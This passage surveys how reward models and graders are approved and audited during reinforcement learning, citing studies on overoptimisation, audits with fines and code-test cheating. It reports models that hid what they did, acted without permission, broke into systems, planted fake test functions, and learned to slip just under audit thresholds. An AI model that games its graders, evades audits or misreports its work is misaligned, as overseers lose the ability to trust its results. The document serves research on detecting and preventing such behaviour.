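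Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. Technical staff might also notice different faults. If a run uses thousands of graders, a chief scientist can't look at each one, and will learn about a bad grader only if someone closer to it reports it.

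A veto would still be more definite than most developers' earlier promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

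### A reward, a training run and a release

News reports about a model that a company held back usually concern a decision that comes after approval of the reward model, though they can sound like reports that the reward model was rejected. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 was about whether to begin training. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it checked its safeguards and the behaviour of models in smaller runs.

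The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra came after training. In the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was not always honest about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Testing a model's behaviour doesn't show whether the reward caused these problems.

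OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, so refusing to release one trained model doesn't settle which rewards the next one should learn from. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Both reviews happen after the graders have shaped the model. A check on the graders before training has to come from the safety case for the run or from something like Anthropic's certification.

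### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and testing of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but it does not require anyone to approve a reward model. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds they have set in advance.

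Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Both articles concern the finished system and cover the reward model mainly through the technical documentation, which must state what the system is designed to optimise for. A provider could probably meet this duty by accurately describing the training objective, without anyone having checked what the reward model had learned.

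Since 2 August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers have a similar duty to document these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's processes under these rules to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A grader that only scores answers during training may never count as deployed, although its faults can reach the public through the model it trains.

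### What the record should hold

If an agent causes harm a year after an approval, someone will want to know what the reviewer saw. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a format that provides a good starting point. Gilbert and colleagues argue that documents describing a model or dataset at one moment miss how a system changes once it learns from feedback and affects the world around it. Their reports have six parts:

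- who owns the system and when it went into use
- what it should optimise, why, and how it might fail
- who runs it, whom it affects, and how they can object
- how the reward, the environment and the measurements work
- how the owners tested it
- when they will revise the report, with a log of changes

They worked through the format for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and for systems that play games, recommend films and control traffic.

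A Reward Report documents a system rather than a decision about it, so an approval needs some additions. The record should identify the exact version of the reward model and every hand-written part, such as the bonus that Rahtz and colleagues added for eating apples. It should also name the reviewers and say how they chose their cases. For the warehouse robot, an entry might read:

> We approve reward model 14, with the hand-written penalty for dropped goods, for use with goods in the March catalogue, except glass, in aisles closed to people. Two reviewers from outside the team watched 300 random clips and the 60 highest-scoring ones, and judged each clip before seeing its score. The model cannot distinguish a dented tin from an intact one, which we accept because tins are cheap. One reviewer wanted more clips of stacked boxes and was overruled.

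The sentence about tins matters because it distinguishes a fault the reviewers knowingly accepted from one they missed. The objection about boxes is useful if a stack later falls over. In its guidelines, OpenAI also asks for dissents and for pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why.

The record should also list every agent trained with the reward model, so that engineers can find them all if a fault turns up later. According to IT之家, OpenAI similarly recommends that developers be able to trace where a misaligned model has generated data or graded other models, and remove the effects. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. Approvals could be stored the same way, so that nobody can add a warning to the record after an accident.

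### The case against approving once

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems.

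Green wrote about people who oversee individual decisions about the public, often as part of a busy job. Someone reviewing a reward model may have better tools and days to examine one objective. But Green's argument still applies if the reviewer misses most faults.

Suppose 10% of a developer's graders are faulty, roughly the share of environments that Anthropic flagged during its freeze, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the good ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty graders, 2.3% of those they approve are faulty. If they catch only 30%, 7.6% are faulty, which is not much better than the 10% with no review. Every approved grader has the same signature in both cases, so a manager who sees only signatures can't tell how effective the review was.

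Checking the trained model afterwards may not reveal what the review missed. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then review the agency's case. The equivalent for reward models would be to test the reviewers. Engineers could train some reward models with known faults, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only 30%, the developer should improve the review before relying on it. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because nobody has thought of the faults that matter most.

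If a reviewer sees only what the team chose to show them, the team can easily shift blame to the reviewer after an accident by saying that someone independent approved the model. OpenAI's proposal puts responsibility on the leaders who run the training, which seems right because they also control the schedule and budget for review. Reviewers should be accountable for how carefully they judged the evidence, but not for tests they had no time to run.

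### An agent that stays unsure

Another objection is that approval may make the agent more dangerous by treating the objective as settled. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. This evidence is reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose the designer chooses weights w̃ for a list of features, such as steps on grass or on lava. The method assumes that, if the designer's true weights are w, the probability of choosing w̃ is proportional to

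exp(β w · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature when an agent follows w̃ in the training environment, and β is again the person's reliability. If that environment has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever weights the designer writes. The true weight for lava then drops out of the formula, and the agent stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

Being unsure isn't enough to keep the agent out of the lava. Suppose every ordinary step costs 1 point. A short route has four ordinary steps and two across lava, and a long route has ten ordinary steps. The agent thinks a lava step could be worth −10, −1 or +5, with equal probability:

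| Value of a lava step | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| −1 | −6 | −10 |
| +5 | +6 | −10 |
| Average | −8 | −10 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their agent choose routes by comparing the worst cases, because an agent that maximises the average takes the short route across lava instead of the long route around it. In their tests, the cautious agent avoided lava that the designer had not planned for, while an agent that took the written reward literally went through it.

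Assuming the worst about anything new would be valuable in a warehouse where something unexpected can appear in an aisle. But a robot that does this may also refuse to cross a harmless new floor mat, and the operator may respond by making it less cautious. The method also works only if the agent can recognize that something is new. If its camera system classifies lava as grass, the agent will walk into it.

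A person can approve a reward model without telling the agent to treat it as certain. The approval can cover only the situations in the record, and the agent can slow down, stop or ask in any others. Someone then has to approve the rule for when the agent does this, and should test the rule on unfamiliar objects, both harmless and dangerous.

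## When an approval stops being valid

An approved reward model can stop being good enough even if it doesn't change. Reviewers mostly see what the agent does before training. Training then steers the agent towards whatever scores highest, which can include behaviour that the reward model overrates and that reviewers almost never saw.

### From rare trick to habit

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a language model's answers contains a trick, and the reward model scores these answers 5 points above all the others. Even a reviewer who reads the highest-scoring of 16 answers to each of 300 prompts has only a 38% chance of seeing the trick.

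How common the trick becomes in training depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

exp(b × score)

and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The weaker the penalty, the larger b is. With b = 1, the trick appears in 1.5% of answers. With b = 2, it appears in 69%. The reward model is the same in both cases, so an approval that doesn't say how hard training may pursue the score could be reasonable in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

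### A score that keeps rising

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this failure, called over-optimisation, by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained other reward models on preference labels from the gold model, then optimised language models to score highly on them. The trained reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

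For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained language model and the starting one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and its training data. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
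|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | about 0 |

A developer with these constants should stop at 20, but finding the constants requires measuring true quality, which the reward model's score can't do. Larger language models gained less from optimisation in these experiments, but they peaked at about the same distance and over-optimised by about the same amount.

Training a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same curve fits these methods.

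A flawed reward model doesn't always produce a rise and a fall, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this depends on whether the model's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that true quality levelled off instead of falling. They trained small Qwen and Llama language models for 600 steps against small reward models, and measured true quality with two larger reward models. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the small reward models' scores had no matching gain in quality, but quality never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues had found that this penalty brought no measurable improvement in gold score at a given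 distance from the starting model. The two results are compatible if the penalty mainly limits how far the model moves, much as stopping training early would.

A language model's behaviour can change a lot while its average quality plateaus. Two of the reward models that Wang, Du and colleagues used had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out pairs (79.8%). Language models trained against one of them left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, and often explained how to look the answer up instead. Language models trained against the other still answered nearly everything, but when asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, they invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before training. A reviewer comparing the two reward models by accuracy could not have predicted either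 result.

### How much optimisation the feedback supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how far a developer can optimise against a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much answers vary in true quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, more optimisation can improve quality. Once K passes the other term, the limit stops rising, but the reward model's score can keep rising.

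One experiment measured how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used for training. It used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and the peak was the highest gold score its picks reached. The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparisons contained no errors. This growth is slow, since √(log M) is only 40% larger for 300,000 comparisons than for 600.

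The result gives a rough estimate of how many more comparisons a larger optimisation budget requires. Picking the best of N answers moves the output by a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If the comparisons were only just enough to support choosing from 16, the formula above implies that choosing from 1,000 needs about 70 times as many. Aouad and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the achievable gain, which puts the factor at nearly 3,500. The range is too wide for planning, but even 70 times the data is far more than most developers would collect for what looks like a minor change of setting.

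In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written. They didn't train a language model against the reward or use human preferences, and they suggest both as next steps.

### Other changes that end an approval

A new environment can make new behaviour possible, as when a road and its verges both change colour and a driving agent's reward model can no longer distinguish them. Changing a single setting can also make new behaviour possible. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose accuracy on questions that needed several searches rose by about 15 percentage points after a change that let it take four turns. According to Verma, the agent could already do these searches but had been running out of turns. A similar limit could keep an agent from using a harmful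 trick, and a reviewer would see no sign of the trick until somebody raised the limit.

A different base model can exploit the same reward model to a different degree. Against one Qwen reward model, 41% of the Qwen language model's gain in score was unearned, compared with 61% of the Llama model's. Wang, Du and colleagues think this is because the Llama model started out weaker and had less real quality to gain, so switching to a weaker model can also be a concern. A stronger model may still be able to use tricks that the old one couldn't. Reward models also scored language models from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. This bias didn't make the reward models easier to exploit, but it means a pass mark set for one language model doesn't carry over to another.

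Changing a grader's prompt creates a new grader. When Wang, Du and colleagues changed the prompt of their language-model judge, they discarded all its earlier judgments. In another test, their judge's first set of labels grouped wrong answers with refusals to answer, and they had to separate the two before the results made sense. A company that rents a grader from another developer may also get a new version without changing anything itself. Regrading a fixed set of stored answers helps detect this. Wang, Du and colleagues ran 50 comparisons through a commercial model a second time and got the same decision in every case.

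| Change | Sign that the approval has lapsed | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| More optimisation | The score rises but an independent measure of quality doesn't | The current agent's highest-scoring behaviour |
| New environment, tool or permission | The agent does things, or meets objects, that the record doesn't mention | Cases from the new environment, and every hand-written part of the reward |
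| Different base model | The new model's top-scoring answers contain new tricks | The best of many answers from the new model, before training |
| New grader prompt or version | Stored answers change places in the ranking | The answers that moved, then the highest-scoring new ones |

For the first two rows the sign may come too late to prevent harm, so it is safer for the approval to end when the change happens. The record can say so in advance. For the coding grader, it might read:

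> This approval ends if the agent gains a tool or permission, if anyone changes the grader's prompt or the model behind it, or if the grader's average score rises for 100 steps while the pass rate on hidden tests does not.

### Logging whole trajectories

The last of those conditions depends on evidence from outside the grader, because the score can rise whether the agent has improved or found a trick. Verma's book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes this problem from Verma's own training runs, which used between one and eight graphics processors and took their rewards from programs instead of learned models.

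The search agent earned reward points for words that matched the correct answer and for words that also appeared in the pages it had retrieved. It lost points for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed requests. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50 and the answers appeared to be well supported by the retrieved pages, but the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

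Verma therefore recommends storing every attempt in full, including the agent's text, its searches, a digest of what they returned, the points from each part of the reward, and whether the attempt was cut off. Each entry also needs the version numbers of the reward and of the program that reads the agent's output. With these logs, someone can recalculate old scores after the reward changes or find when a trick first appeared. Where storage is limited, Verma suggests logging every test attempt and a sample of training attempts.

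The book's evidence that something went wrong is more reliable than its explanation. According to the text, accuracy and reward diverged at around step 1,302, but a table in the same chapter shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. The text also describes the agent as learning to search a lot, while the table shows about one search per question. Checking the trajectories could settle both points, which is a fair reason to keep them.

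Verma repaired the reward by letting the extra points count only when the answer was at least partly right. They count for nothing if the answer shares no words with the correct one, and for 73% of their value if it matches fully. Verma reports that the cheating then stopped. A repair like this changes the reward, so the old approval doesn't cover it. The same applies to a reward model that engineers retrain on new feedback during a run. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

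### Random audits with fines

Instead of waiting for a sign of trouble, a developer can check a share of the agent's answers throughout training and let the results affect the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues tried this with a Qwen language model and a Qwen reward model. An answer that escaped an audit received the ordinary reward model's score. An audited answer received

gold score − F × max(0, excess − τ)

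where the excess is how far the ordinary score exceeds the gold score, τ is the amount of excess tolerated, and F sets the size of the fine. For example, suppose an answer's ordinary score is 3, its gold score is 1, and τ is 1. Without an audit it earns 3. With an audit it earns −4 if F is 5, or −49 if F is 50.

The researchers compared frequent small fines with rare large ones, keeping the audit rate multiplied by F equal to 1. Two language models from another family then judged how often the trained model's answer was better than the starting model's, on 300 prompts:

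| Audits | F | Runs | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 66.6% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 3 | 67.2% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 3 | 70.9% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 3 | 71.4% |
| 5% at random, no fine | 0 | 3 | 68.0% |
| Targeted, 8.2% in practice | 20 | 3 | 73.1% |
| Every answer scored by the gold models | – | 2 | 75.7% |

Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that frequent mild audits work better than rare severe ones, with a gain of about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, but nearly all of the gain came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many audits and added half a percentage point, which is less than the variation between runs at 5%. Rare, heavy fines seem to work less well partly because a few fined answers dominate each training update.

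The targeted audits checked answers that one reward model scored much higher than another did. Wang, Du and colleagues call random audits equally efficient, because both kinds gained about the same per audit. But each extra random audit added less as the audit rate rose, so a fairer comparison would be with random audits at a rate of 8.2%, which they didn't run. Judging by the results at 5% and 20%, those would have reached about 71%, two points below the targeted audits. The targeted audits' advantage over random audits at 5% was not statistically significant.

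When a fixed rule determines which answers are audited, the agent can also learn to avoid triggering it. With targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold (an excess of 3.7%, compared with 0.1% with random audits), though the difference could be due to chance.

The language models in this study had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, all the prompts were in English, and the audits covered only one pairing of language model and reward model. The auditors were also reward models. At a 5% audit rate, a run required about 15,000 checks, which would take a person 256 hours at a minute each.

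### Spending strong checks where cheating pays

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied a more clear-cut kind of cheating. A language model writes programs, and a simple check, such as running some tests, determines whether each one passes. The model can cheat by supplying its own test function, which the grader then runs. A stronger check, the problem's real test suite, catches this, but the paper assumes the developer can run it on only some answers.

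The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. How strongly it reinforces a cheating answer depends on how many others in the group pass. In a group of K answers of which k pass the cheap check, each passing answer gets an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

In a group of 16 answers, the normalized advantage of a passing answer is 2.56 if two pass and 0.56 if twelve do. A cheat therefore has the most influence on training when few other answers pass, so Li and colleagues apply the strong checks to whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they have used up the budget.

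Li and colleagues also score a caught cheat as far below a failing answer as a passing answer is above it. In their coding task, a passing answer scores 3.5, a failing answer 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5, so training discourages the cheat as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged it. If caught cheats only received the failing score, then in a group where every passing answer was a cheat, all the answers would have the same score and the model would learn nothing from them.

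All runs started from a model that cheated on about a quarter of its answers. With a budget that covered a third of the passing answers, these audits brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order with the same budget rule and penalty left cheating at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% with no audits. The successful runs also used about half as many strong checks, because the budget was a share of the passing answers and fewer answers passed once cheating stopped. On a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, the method used 28% as many strong checks as auditing everything, and the trained models' accuracy differed by no more than about two percentage points.

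The size of the budget and the penalty both mattered. The method worked in both runs at a budget of 20% but failed in both at 10%, leaving cheating at 40% and 45%. With a much heavier penalty at 10%, cheating fell to 2% for a while, then rose to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% soon after training resumed. Anyone who checked the agent at the low point would have thought the problem was solved. When caught cheats received only the failing score, even checking every passing answer left cheating at 21% in one of three runs.

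Random audits helped in one study and failed in the other, probably because the faults were different. Padding and overconfident detail can slightly raise the scores of many answers, so almost any audited answer contains something to correct. Supplying a fake test function is a single trick, which spreads unless training discourages it more than it rewards it.

Li and colleagues trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters for only 40 steps, and they haven't tested whether the cheating returns after longer training. They also treated the strong check as reliable, and they warn that training would push the model towards any blind spots in it. For most learned objectives, people can't run a test suite, so the check is more likely to have blind spots than to be reliable.

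### One review or many

Reviewing the reward model before training can catch a fault before any agent learns it, and may require only a few hundred cases. Reviewers who check during training can see how the agent has changed, but by the time they find a fault, the agent has already started to learn it.

| | One approval before training | Repeated checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few hundred cases, once | A few hundred cases each time, or thousands of automatic audits |
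| Harm before anyone finds a fault | None, if the reviewer finds it | Wasted training, and real damage if the agent acts outside a simulator |
| Faults it catches best | A wrong objective, unsafe permissions, tricks the agent already uses | Tricks that training invents or makes common |
| Faults it tends to miss | Behaviour too rare to appear beforehand | Mistakes that the stronger check makes too |

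The strongest reason to repeat the review is that training moves a model so far. Picking the best of 256 answers, already a demanding test before training, corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.5. Wang, Du and colleagues' models finished training at between 112 and 261. KL divergence doesn't compare the two methods exactly, but a gap this large suggests that the first review covers only the early part of training. In a pilot run, the researchers' model passed a KL divergence of 4 before the first scheduled measurement, so they had to start again and measure more often.

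It would therefore make sense to schedule reviews by divergence rather than date. If the first review covers a divergence of 4.5 and each later one happens when the divergence has doubled, a run that ends at 261 needs only five more, at 9, 18, 36, 72 and 144. At 300 high-scoring answers per review, those five come to 1,500 answers, which a person could read. Nobody has tested this schedule, and a trick could still spread between two reviews, so automatic audits would need to run between them.

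The first review is also the best time to test the stronger check that later audits will rely on. If reviewers find that the hidden tests accept a program that does nothing, engineers can fix the tests before thousands of audits depend on them. The review also provides stored answers and baseline measurements for later checks to compare against. If a robot could injure someone, or an agent could delete a customer's files, later checks can't make up for skipping the first review, because the first failure may be irreversible.

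When a later check finds a fault, engineers can use the logs to estimate when it began and go back to a version of the agent from before then, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training. They then have to repair the reward and get it approved again, or the agent will probably relearn the same trick.

Some checks should never affect the reward. In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment, auditing 2% of answers cut the unearned share of the gain, as measured by the gold models, from 41% to 20%, but the answers barely improved according to the separate judges. Once the audit results were part of the reward, training partly targeted the gold score, so the researchers needed judges not used in training to find out whether the audits had worked.
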